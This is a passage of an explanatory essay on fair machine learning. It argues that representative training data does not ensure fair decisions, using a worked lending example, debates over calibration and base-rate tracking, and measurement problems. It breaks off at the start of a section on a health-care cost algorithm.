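# Why representative training data is not enough for fair machine learning

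## What representative data is and what it is compared with

Fair machine learning is a field of research on computer systems that learn from records of past cases and then help people decide who gets a loan, a job, medical care or release from jail. Researchers study when these systems treat people unfairly, why it happens and what anyone can do about it. People often blame records that left some people out or got them wrong, and sometimes better records would fix the problem. But a dataset can match a population exactly and still lead to decisions that many people judge unfair. An exact match shows only that the data describes the world accurately as it is. Judging whether the decisions are fair requires a further standard, which somebody has to choose and defend.

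### How a model learns from past cases

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, occupation and existing debts, and a label, which is the recorded outcome to predict, in this case whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data. A program starts with a rough formula linking features to labels, compares the formula's predictions with the recorded labels, and repeatedly adjusts the formula to reduce the errors until further adjustment stops helping. The finished formula is the model. It gives each new applicant a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to applicants who score above a cutoff it chooses.

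Developers normally hold back some records to test a model. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe a loan-approval team with 1,000 records that trains on 600, uses 100 to choose between versions of the model and tests the chosen version on the remaining 300. Testing on separate records shows whether the model has memorised its training cases, but it cannot reveal a flaw that all 1,000 records share.

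The training procedure also doesn't distinguish the patterns worth carrying forward from the rest. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) notes that nearly all learning algorithms produce models that partly "mirror" the statistics of the historical data. It gives the example of a university that predicts student success from the records of past students. If racism at the university has held minority students back, the records show lower success rates for them, and the model gives new minority students a lower chance of success. The base rate, which is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, causes most of the trouble. If 60% of one group and 40% of another repay their loans, a model that mirrors its data well will give the first group higher scores on average.

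### Protected attributes and proxies

Protected attributes are traits, especially race and sex, whose use in deciding how to treat people is restricted by law and common morality. Deleting them from the data often achieves little, because permitted features, called proxies, carry the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the usual example of a lender whose model has no access to race but uses ZIP code to predict repayment. Because American housing is segregated, ZIP code correlates strongly with race, and the lender may end up refusing mostly the same people as if it had used race directly.

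Philosophers and lawyers give at least four answers to how closely a feature must be related to race before a ban on using race should cover it too. The simplest is that a strong correlation is enough, though its direction then matters, since nearly every graduate of a women's college is a woman but most women never attended one. Another answer depends on why the feature is predictive. If attending a women's college predicts failure as a software engineer only because sex does, then attendance is a proxy for sex. On this test, ZIP code is probably not a proxy for race, since it also carries information about wealth, which itself affects repayment. People who find that result hard to accept may prefer a historical test, on which ZIP code is a proxy because past housing discrimination helped to create the correlation.

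The last answer depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court considered a hiring preference for veterans, almost all of whom were men at the time. The court declined to treat the preference as sex discrimination because it saw no evidence that the legislature had adopted it to keep women out.

(The word has a second use in the field. Suresh and Guttag, among others, call a credit score a "proxy" for creditworthiness, meaning a measurable stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. That is a question about what the data records and has no necessary connection with protected attributes.)

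### What "representative" means

In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the word "representativeness" through more than a century of statistics and find that it never had a single fixed meaning. Three of its meanings matter for fairness.

One meaning of "representative" is that a sample matches the population proportionally. When the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, he aimed for an "approximate miniature" of the population. Engineers still use the word this way. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines a representative sample as one that contains key characteristics in a similar proportion to the population. Someone still has to decide which characteristics are key, because no sample can match on every variable and every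 combination of variables unless it is the whole population. The white paper also points out that nobody can demonstrate a match without knowing how the characteristics are distributed in the population.

Another meaning is coverage, where the data includes enough examples of every group for the model to work well on each. This can conflict with matching the population's proportions. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. If the dataset has the same proportion, the model has little data about pregnant people to learn from. To get coverage, the builders would have to include a higher proportion of pregnant people than the population has, so the dataset would no longer match it.

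The evidence that coverage matters is more mixed than the usual advice to add more data from minority groups suggests. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers gradually removed a disadvantaged group from the training data until none of its members remained, and measured the gap between groups in how often the model correctly identified people who had the predicted outcome. On most datasets the gap hardly moved, and on two it shrank slightly. The effect was larger on the NIH dataset, where the disadvantaged group had supplied nearly half of the training cases. The gap plausibly changed little on most datasets because features often relate to outcomes in much the same way in both groups, so a model trained on one can work for the other. Where the relationship differs, as it may for heart attack symptoms in women and men, missing data should do more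 harm.

The remaining meaning is typicality, where one case stands for many. Chasalow and Levy's example is *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, which readers took as a portrait of ordinary America. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible" of American life. They also wrote that Muncie's small Black and foreign-born population made it unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents' answers out of their results. Their view of what was typical depended a good deal on an idea of who counted as American.

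Training data can include the right number of people from each group without those people being typical of the group. According to research reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some facial recognition tools performed worse on women because they were trained on photographs of celebrities. Famous women tend to wear more makeup than other women, so the tools learned to treat makeup as a sign of being female, and adding more photographs of famous women would not have corrected this.

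Machine-learning researchers shift between all of these senses. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) collects examples, including papers that call data representative because nobody filtered it. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone" and that a speaker has to specify whom the data represents and in what respect. The proportional sense raises the question about fairness most sharply, because data that is representative in this sense can match the world exactly as it is.

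### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense, as "deviation from a standard". An estimate is statistically biased if it departs from the true population value. A judgment is morally biased if it departs from a moral norm, and legally biased if it departs from the law. Something can be biased by one of these standards and unbiased by another.

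Danks and London illustrate the difference between statistical and moral bias with two professions. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions have a large statistical bias relative to the general population. Judging whether either is also morally biased requires a well-defined moral standard and facts about how people enter the profession, which can't be read off the percentages. They think the shortage of women in engineering is more suspicious, because there is a history of workplace discrimination against women but not against men, though they allow that something objectionable may also be keeping men out of speech pathology.

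The choice of standard matters even when no moral question is involved. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be statistically unbiased as a model of driving in Pittsburgh but badly biased as a model of driving in the United States. Standards can also conflict. Danks and London describe an algorithm that distributes healthcare and so helps shape the future population. Its builders might deliberately train it on unrepresentative data, accepting statistical bias to avoid moral bias. In other cases, a trait that the law forbids a decision-maker to use helps predict the outcome, so a system must either break the legal standard by using the trait or depart from the statistical one by ignoring it.

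Danks and London also consider a case in which sex correlates with a trait that affects job performance. Nobody would object to an employer using the trait, but it is too hard to measure. They say they have no definite answer to whether the employer may use sex instead. This is the reverse of the ZIP code case, because the protected attribute would stand in for a permitted one.

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), an article in *Bioethics*, argues that calling an algorithm biased, at least in policy, institutional or activist settings, already makes a moral demand to fix it, restrict its use, or compensate the people it wronged. The article considers a purely descriptive definition, on which an algorithm is biased if it predicts more accurately for some classes of people than for others. It rejects this definition for these settings because people do not use the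 word that way, listeners will hear an accusation whatever the speaker meant, and a useful social norm against discrimination might weaken if the word lost its moral charge. The article then criticizes many critics of algorithms on the grounds that anyone who makes a public demand of others owes them a justification that nobody could reasonably dispute, while most accounts of bias rest on egalitarian ideas of justice that people can and do dispute.

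This seems right about ordinary speech, but Danks and London's definition can accommodate it if the speaker names the standard each time. Unlike "statistically biased," "morally biased" implies that something ought to be corrected, and most of the confusion comes from leaving out the adverb.

### The gap between data and world, and the gap between world and ideal

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) distinguish the world according to data, the world as it is, and the world as it should and could be. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, caused by skewed sampling or measurement error. Societal bias is a mismatch between the world as it is and the world as it should and could be. It consists of past injustice and objectionable social structures, which accurate data records.

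Selective labels are a form of statistical bias specific to data about decisions. A bank finds out whether somebody repays only if it lends to that person. The applicants it turned away have features but no label, so they drop out of the training data, leaving only the people whom earlier loan officers approved. Similarly, a defendant who stays in jail until trial cannot be rearrested, so a dataset for predicting rearrest contains only the people whom judges released.

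If judges never released a certain kind of person, the data has no outcomes for people of that kind. An analyst can extrapolate from the others, but models often perform poorly on people unlike those in the training data. The analyst can instead assume that the judges were right and that everyone they held would have offended, a convenient assumption that Mitchell and colleagues say is unlikely to hold. Still, the fault is in the records, and better records would fix it. For instance, a bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays.

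Accurate and representative data can still have societal bias. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of such data on loan applicants' incomes, which by definition has no statistical bias. If employers have systematically paid women less, the data still has societal bias, and a lender who relies on it may help to perpetuate the difference. The two biases can also reinforce each other. Heavier policing of some neighbourhoods makes arrests a misleading measure of crime, which is statistical bias with a social cause. Even a perfect count of crimes would have societal bias, because crime rates themselves reflect unequal social structures.

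Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for nearly the same thing. It arises, they write, "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled", when the world as it is or was leads to a model that does harm. Their example is word embeddings, lists of numbers that a program learns from large bodies of text to represent the meanings of words. In these embeddings, "nurse" is close to words for women and "engineer" is close to words for men, and embeddings trained on text from a particular decade reflect that decade's prejudices.

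Some notation shows why more data does not remove historical bias. *X* and *Y* are the true features and outcomes of everyone in the population. A sampling function *s* selects the people in the dataset, and two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn their true features and outcomes into recorded ones, *X′* and *Y′*. Selective labels are a fault in *s*, and a misrecorded income is a fault in *r*. Historical bias is already in *X* and *Y* before sampling or measurement, so collecting more records through the same *s*, *r* and *t* only brings in more of it.

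People drew this distinction long before machine learning. Chasalow and Levy describe a dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the same as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit. The companies cited census figures that showed higher Black mortality. Campaigners, who from 1884 won anti-discrimination laws in a number of northern states, made two arguments. They said that mortality under slavery was no guide to the lives of free people, or in other words, that the data no longer represented the population. They also said that equal treatment in insurance was "a matter of right", whatever the mortality tables showed, so new figures could have refuted only their first argument.

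### The lending example

Real datasets usually contain both statistical and societal bias, which makes it hard to tell which one an objection is about. An invented case can include one without the other.

A bank receives 1,200 loan applications, 600 each from groups A and B, where group membership is a protected attribute. Group A has 400 high earners and 200 low earners, while group B has 200 high earners and 400 low earners. In both groups, 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners repay. So 320 + 40 = 360 members of A repay, a base rate of 60%, and 160 + 80 = 240 members of B repay, a base rate of 40%.

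The data is complete and free of error. The bank has the true income and repayment outcome of all 1,200 applicants, as though it had once lent to all of them, so there are no selective labels. Repayment is exactly what the bank cares about, and future applicants will resemble these. The bank trains a model with income as the only input. The model gives each high earner a score of 0.8 and each low earner 0.2. The bank lends to anyone who scores above 0.5, so it lends to all the high earners and nobody else.

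| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 600 |
| High income | 400 | 200 |
| High income and repay | 320 | 160 |
| Low income | 200 | 400 |
| Low income and repay | 40 | 80 |
| Base rate of repayment | 60% | 40% |
| Approved for a loan | 400 (67%) | 200 (33%) |

Members of A are twice as likely as members of B to get a loan (67% against 33%), yet a search finds no fault in the data. The dataset is the whole population, so its proportions match exactly. It covers every combination of group and income well, with at least 200 people in each. Another 1,200 records in the same proportions would produce the same model, which predicts correctly for 480 of the 600 applicants in each group. The stipulations also rule out selective labels, which would have been a serious fault. If the bank had previously lent only to high earners, two-thirds of its records would describe members of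 A, and it would not know that 120 low earners would have repaid.

Income carries information about group membership, since two in three high earners belong to A. Whether that makes it a worrying proxy depends on the test. Income predicts repayment equally well within each group, so its predictive power does not come from its correlation with group membership, and it passes the test of predictive power. The result of the historical test depends on why members of B earn less.

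The *Bioethics* article describes a very similar bank, but adds that the minority group has lower incomes and weaker credit histories because its members have faced discrimination in education, housing and work. According to the article, some people will still call the algorithm unbiased because it accurately assesses the likelihood of repayment. Others will call it biased because it widens an objectionable inequality, or because injustice has shaped the likelihood it measures.

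The table fits that history, but it fits equally well with one in which members of B are mostly younger and have not yet reached their best-paid years. The 1,200 records would be the same in both cases, and so would the model. Anyone who finds the loans fair in one case and unfair in the other must be using a standard from outside the data.

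## The view that an accurate picture of the world is the standard

On the view that accuracy is the standard, the bank's scores in the lending example are fair whether discrimination or ordinary age differences lie behind B's lower incomes. They show how likely each applicant is to repay, as reliably for members of B as for members of A. If injustice lowered B's incomes, the injustice is in schools and workplaces, and somebody should correct it there. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, take this position on predicting crime. They accept that past discrimination helped to produce the differences in reoffending between racial groups in the US, but think it misleading to call an algorithm or its training data "unfair for accurately identifying existing statistical patterns".

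The philosopher Brian Hedden supports a similar division of labour in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines a city that wants to charge drivers for entering at rush hour. The charge would fall hardest on poor drivers. Exempting them would reduce traffic less, so the city would do better to keep the charge and cut income tax for low earners. Similarly, a society that wants accurate predictions and less inequality can pursue the two separately. Hedden admits that the tax cut may be politically impossible, and that a company selling a prediction tool has no power over taxes. In some such cases, he thinks there is good reason to modify the tool or stop using it, even though the tool itself is fair.

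### Calibration within groups

Defenders of this view want a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it. The usual formal version is calibration within groups. If *s* is the score, *Y* is 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else, and *G* is the group, then for every score *r* and every group *g*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *s* = *r*, *G* = *g*) = *r*

In each group in the lending example, 80% of the people who score 0.8 repay their loans, and 20% of those who score 0.2 do. So the bank's model is perfectly calibrated.

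A weaker version requires only that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. A model that gave high earners 0.2 and low earners 0.8 would pass this version even though its scores are backwards.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that many US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, does not take account of sex, and its scores show what goes wrong without calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that in Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, compared with more than 60% for men with the same score. Women who scored seven were about as risky as men who scored five. A judge who detained everyone with a seven or above would therefore hold women to a stricter standard, probably without knowing it. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues more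 generally that using miscalibrated scores is equivalent to using the wrong cutoff, and concludes that a fair procedure needs calibration once somebody has chosen the right cutoff.

Wisconsin deals with the problem by using separate tools for men and women, a practice its Supreme Court approved in 2016. So the accuracy standard sometimes requires a decision-maker to use a protected attribute, although many people expect fairness to forbid this.

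The view has to demand that scores use the relevant information available, as well as being calibrated. Suppose the bank throws away its income records and gives every member of A a score of 0.6 and every member of B a score of 0.4. These scores are still perfectly calibrated, since 60% of A and 40% of B repay. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the bank lends to everyone in A and nobody in B, and turns away 160 high earners who would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that scores people by ZIP code alone can keep its scores calibrated while ignoring the incomes and credit histories that would have shown many Black applicants to be good risks.

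### Hedden's coins and rooms

Calibration is one of many statistical criteria that people have proposed as necessary for fairness, and some of these criteria conflict. When base rates differ between groups, for example, no model can be calibrated and also make mistakes equally often in every group, except in special cases. Hedden lists eleven of the proposed criteria and argues that only calibration within groups might be necessary.

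He looks for a perfectly fair algorithm and checks which criteria it violates, because a criterion that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate is not necessary for fairness. Every real algorithm is controversial, so he invents one. Each person gets a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

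Hedden then chooses the coins so that the two rooms have the same base rate, and supposes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted to land heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Land tails but predicted heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
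| Land heads but predicted tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All mistakes | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B, because the coins there are closer to 0.5 and harder to predict. It violates all ten of the other criteria at once, but it can't violate calibration, since each score is the coin's chance of heads. Hedden also gives a reason to think calibration is necessary for fairness. If a score of 0.7 were stronger evidence about members of one group than about members of another, anyone interpreting it would have to consider group membership, which seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

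The obvious objection is that people are not coins. *People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, argues that morally distinct types of predictions call for different fairness constraints (as summarised in Hertweck 2023). Hedden concedes that his rooms are nothing like races, since nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and the room has no effect on the coin. He replies that a single counterexample, however artificial, refutes a claim of necessity. He also offers a version in which people got their features through an unjust process before being assigned to rooms.

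This refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates between two groups. But a critic could make the narrower claim that fairness requires them between groups whose members' prospects have been shaped by injustice against those groups. Neither version of the example counts against that claim, because both assign people to rooms at random.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that even calibration is necessary for fairness. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he argues that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in hiring without algorithms, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

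### Base-rate tracking

In 2022, Benjamin Eva, another philosopher, proposed a different accuracy criterion called base-rate tracking, which requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In the lending example, the average score is 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, which matches the base rates, so the model passes. Averages of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B would exaggerate the real difference, and an average of 0.5 in both groups would hide it. Eva thinks both would be unfair.

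*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that any model that is calibrated within groups also tracks base rates. A group's base rate is the average of the shares of people with the outcome at each score, weighted by the proportion of the group with that score. Under calibration, the share at each score equals the score, so the group's base rate equals its average score. The difference between two groups' average scores therefore equals the difference between their base rates, which is what base rate tracking requires.

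The converse is false. In one of their examples, the first group has a base rate of 2/3 and everyone in it scores 5/6, while the second has a base rate of 1/3 and everyone in it scores 1/2. The scores are miscalibrated because they are all 1/6 too high, but the difference between the groups' scores is 1/3, the same as the difference between their base rates.

A model that satisfies only weak calibration can fail to track base rates, and COMPAS seems to be an example. *Reevaluating COMPAS* reports that the tool is weakly calibrated by race, but that its average scores for ethnic groups differ significantly from what their actual reoffending rates would justify.

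### One cutoff for everyone

To decide whom to lend to, the bank needs a cutoff as well as accurate scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should normally set one cutoff for everyone, based on the costs and benefits of the decision. If the bank gains *g* when a loan is repaid and loses *l* when the borrower defaults, then a loan to someone who will repay with probability *p* is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. This is positive when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*), a formula that does not include group membership. The cutoff is 0.5 if the bank loses as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, and 0.75 if it loses three times as much. In the lending example, the same people would get loans at either cutoff.

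If the bank lowered the cutoff for B so that its low earners could borrow, four in five of those borrowers would default. The bank would lose money, and the defaulters would face fees and worse credit. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that when costs and benefits fall mostly within the borrower's own community, and are about the same for everybody, the cutoff that is best for society is also best for each community.

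The best-known advocates of a single cutoff treat it as a good starting point and would give it up where the consequences were bad enough. They accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify different cutoffs, and that a bank might improve the long-run distribution of wealth by lending to some groups on easier terms. In a longer version of the paper (2023), Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues go further and advise designers to weigh the consequences of each policy directly.

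Accurate scores can also lead to decisions that look less like the world than the scores do. In the lending example, the groups' repayment rates differ by 20 percentage points, but their approval rates differ by 33. Steland (2026), in *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification*, proposes a criterion that rules this out. "Representative fairness" requires the decisions to have the same distribution as the true outcomes at every value of some chosen variable *Z*:

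P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Z*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Z*)

Here *Ŷ* is the predicted label, and *Z* is usually not a protected attribute. Steland's example of *Z* is the size of the loan. The method adjusts the cutoff as *Z* changes until the proportions match. On a well-known credit dataset, it predicted 72.2% of new cases correctly, close to what neural networks achieve.

If *Z* were group membership in the lending example, the bank would have to approve 360 members of A and 240 members of B. It would still make 600 loans, but it would refuse 40 high earners from A and lend to 40 low earners from B instead. It could then expect 456 borrowers to repay, down from 480. A single cutoff and representative fairness are both ways of being faithful to the facts, but they lead the bank to lend to different people.

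Steland also warns that any bias in the recorded outcomes passes into the decisions, which "can be problematic" if the data contains historical bias. Steland suggests training on a curated random sample without such bias and checking it against other fairness measures. But to curate the sample, somebody has to decide which patterns in the world are unjust, and representative fairness doesn't help with that decision.

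### Checking whether the picture is accurate

If accuracy is the standard, then unfairness is a fault in the data or the model, and the remedies are ordinary statistical ones. Developers compare their sample with the population, test calibration in each group and collect more data where the model does badly. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* that in many settings a model trained only to predict well will be calibrated by group. A calibration failure is therefore a useful clue that something was left out, as sex was left out of COMPAS.

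A difference in overall accuracy is much weaker evidence. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that, in simple cases, even the best possible model can be expected to perform better for some groups than others. Hedden's room B, where the coins are hard to predict, is an example.

Matching the population's proportions can also leave a developer unable to tell whether the model works for a small group. If a minority makes up 2% of the population, a proportional sample of 10,000 records has 200 from the minority and 9,800 from everyone else. If half of each group repays, the standard error of the estimated repayment rate, √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*), is about 3.5 percentage points for the minority and 0.5 for the majority. The minority estimate could easily be 6 points out, while the majority estimate will rarely be out by more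 than 1. To estimate both rates with equal precision, the developer would have to draw half the records from 2% of the population.

Calibration is even harder to test, because the auditor has to divide each group by score. With ten equally full bands, each band has only 20 minority records, and the standard error in a band near 50% is 11 points. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that common measures of calibration error are biased by sample size, and that fairness audits had overlooked this. The measures are biased because they count chance deviations in either direction as error. In a band near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model would appear to be wrong by about 9 points for the minority and about 1 point for the majority, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model is unfair when the difference comes from sample size.

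*Representation Matters* (Esther Rolf and colleagues, 2021) studies how many records should come from each group, using a formula in which a group's error falls as the number of its own records grows, and also as the whole dataset grows. In the simplest case, only a group's own records help, the groups are equally hard to predict, and doubling a group's records halves the part of its error that more data can remove. Average error over the whole population is then lowest when each group's share of the records is proportional to the square root of its share of the population. For a 2% minority, this comes to about 12.5%, or 1,250 of the 10,000 records. The calculation gives the minority no special weight; its share of the records exceeds 2% because an extra record improves predictions more for a group with few records.

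The best-known evidence that having too few examples of a group does harm comes from face analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They chose the photographs to include many more dark-skinned faces than the usual test sets. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that the shortage of dark-skinned faces in popular datasets may be to blame.

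The companies have long since replaced the software these figures describe. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for a paper published in 2019, all three companies' newer versions made fewer errors on darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's error rate for them had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Gaps remain in other uses. In December 2025 the British government published tests by the National Physical Laboratory in which the police's face-search software, at some settings, produced false matches for Black and Asian people more often than for white people.

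The experiments described earlier suggest that coverage matters less if features relate to outcomes in much the same way in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that representative data is most valuable where group membership helps predict the outcome, which is also where the case for letting the model use group membership is strongest. People who want both representative data and models that ignore group membership are therefore in an awkward position. Still, checking whether a model trained on one group works for the others requires data on every group.

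Sometimes the data contain too little information about each person. In the lending example, 80 low earners in B would repay but get no loan, compared with 40 in A. More records of the same kind would not help the bank find them, but a new feature, such as a history of paying rent on time, might. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recommends acquiring more data on groups with lower average outcomes, because uncertainty tends to hurt their creditworthy members most. A lender that can't tell people apart judges each of them by something close to the group's average.

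### Treating different people the same

Giving two groups the same average score violates Eva's criterion if their base rates differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes requires people to ignore real differences. At an airport, everyone's bags go through the scanner, though some passengers are much less likely than others to be carrying a weapon. Most people think this is fair, and many would object if security staff searched only passengers from higher-risk groups.

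Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, gives an example that favours accuracy. If women reoffend much less than men, it would be "manifestly unfair" to predict that they will reoffend at a similar rate. The COMPAS figures make this hard to dismiss, since a woman could lose her freedom because of such a prediction.

Hedden's distinction between predictions and decisions can reconcile the two cases. Scanning every bag is a decision, and an airport could make it even if it had perfectly accurate risk scores showing that some passengers are more dangerous than others. Corbett-Davies and Goel could add that scanning a bag is such a small burden compared with missing a bomb that every passenger is above the right cutoff. That explains the practice but probably not the feeling behind it, since many people would still object to singling out a group if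 scanners were scarce and doing so saved money. If they are right, accurate scores may be necessary for fairness but do not settle how people should be treated.

### Which group a score describes

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, the philosopher Lily Hu (2024) disputes the idea that calibrated scores mean the same for everyone. She imagines Emily, a white woman of 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10, from a tool that is calibrated by race and by age. Among people who score 8, the outcome rate is 80% for white people, for Black people, for 20-year-olds and for 35-year-olds. But the tool is not calibrated by sex, and at that score the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. For white women of 20, like Emily, it is 70%.

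So Emily's score means 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which group she is placed in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A judge can use calibration by race to interpret Emily's score only if her race is the right group to place her in, and nobody has argued that it is. Developers cannot solve the problem by calibrating for every possible group, because unless a model predicts perfectly, the people it is wrong about form a group for which it is miscalibrated.

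One reply is to calibrate for a great many overlapping groups, a technique called multicalibration. Hu agrees that this can make predictions more accurate but says it only approaches a solution, because some groups will always be left out. Another reply is that calibration is only meant to guarantee accuracy on average. Hu says it is then "cold comfort" to Emily to learn that white people on average are scored as accurately as Black people. Hedden's own version is that miscalibration is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. Hu objects that a judge who acts on Emily's score alone is not treating her as a white person any more than as a woman or a 20-year-old.

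Hu's argument defeats the claim that calibration by race fixes what an individual's score means, but it is a weaker objection to using calibration as a test. The Broward County figures still showed that judges were getting misleading scores for women, and Hu accepts that people who use calibration as a diagnostic may be unmoved. The result can depend heavily on which groups someone chooses to test, however, as Eva's earlier work shows. Eva imagines an insurer that gives drivers with good credit a 5% risk of an accident and drivers with bad credit 10%. In fact, all young drivers have a risk of 3.75%, while old drivers have a risk of 2.5% if their credit is good and 5% if it is bad. Young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so the scores track base rates by age, and Eva considers them fair to both age groups.

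Hu disagrees because old drivers with good credit get the same score as young drivers who are 50% riskier, and they gain little from the undeserved advantage given to old drivers with bad credit. The insurer also sorts young drivers by credit score, which has nothing to do with their accidents. Eva replies that fairness concerns groups that matter for social, political or historical reasons, which might include age groups but not groups defined by age and credit score together. This is a sensible way to choose groups, but it relies on judgments about history and society that measures of accuracy cannot provide.

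## The view that data must record the thing that matters

Calibration compares a score with the recorded outcome, so a perfectly calibrated score can still mislead if the records measure the wrong thing. On the view that data must record what matters, measuring the wrong thing explains most of the unfairness in seemingly accurate data. A decision-maker cares about a construct, such as medical need, but the model predicts a label that stands in for it, such as medical spending. If the label understates the construct more for one group than for another, the model's predictions will too. The solution is to measure the construct better, which doesn't require departing from the truth.

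*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) traces many documented harms to mismatches of this kind. One example is Britain's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received within a one-month window. If an employer paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month. It had the right amount and date for each payment, but the total was two months' wages.

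### Construct, observed and decision spaces

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe decision-making using three "spaces", each with a distance that expresses how alike two people or outcomes are. The construct space contains the features the decision-maker would ideally use. The observed space contains what someone has managed to measure, and the decision space contains the outcomes.

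Their running example is a college that wants to admit students with potential, which it believes includes grit, or perseverance towards a goal. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college asks applicants to describe themselves in a survey. Grit belongs to the construct space, the survey score to the observed space, and the offer or rejection to the decision space.

Friedler and colleagues define fairness as a relation between the construct space and the decision space. If *f* is the decision procedure and ε and ε′ are small distances, then for any two applicants *x* and *y*:

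*d*(*x*, *y*) ≤ ε implies *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) ≤ ε′

The first distance is in the construct space and the second is in the decision space, so applicants who are nearly alike in what matters must get nearly the same decision. The college can't check this directly, because it sees only survey scores, grades and test results. Random errors in these measurements affect everyone. "Structural bias" arises when measurement distorts the distances between groups more than the distances within them. For instance, research suggests that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African-American students. A college that treats applicants with equal SAT scores the same may therefore be treating equally able applicants differently.

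### A biased label in the lending example

The lending example excludes this problem because the records show exactly what the bank cares about, so on this view the bank's loans are fair. But suppose the bank records anyone who ever pays late as a defaulter. Suppose also that nobody in A pays late, but a quarter of the members of B who repay in full pay late at least once, perhaps because their employers pay them irregularly. The recorded repayment rate for B's high earners is then 120 in 200, or 60%, although 160 of them repay in full.

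If the bank scores people on income alone, all high earners score 0.73 (440 in 600), and with a cutoff of 0.7 they all get loans. An auditor comparing these scores with the records would find them miscalibrated within each group and might advise the bank to score the groups separately. High earners in group A would then score 0.8 and those in group B 0.6. These scores would be perfectly calibrated to the records, but the bank would refuse all 200 of B's high earners, who are as likely to repay as A's.

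Experiments on medical images have found a similar pattern. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a random 25% of the people with a disease in one group as healthy. When models could not easily tell the groups apart, the false labels made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, because the models could learn the correct pattern from the other group. As the groups became easier to tell apart, accuracy fell more for the group with the false labels. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* likewise found that biased labels combined with proxies can make models far more unfair than a shortage of records from the disadvantaged group does.

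### The health-care cost study

The best-known case of a misleading label comes from American medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial tool that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

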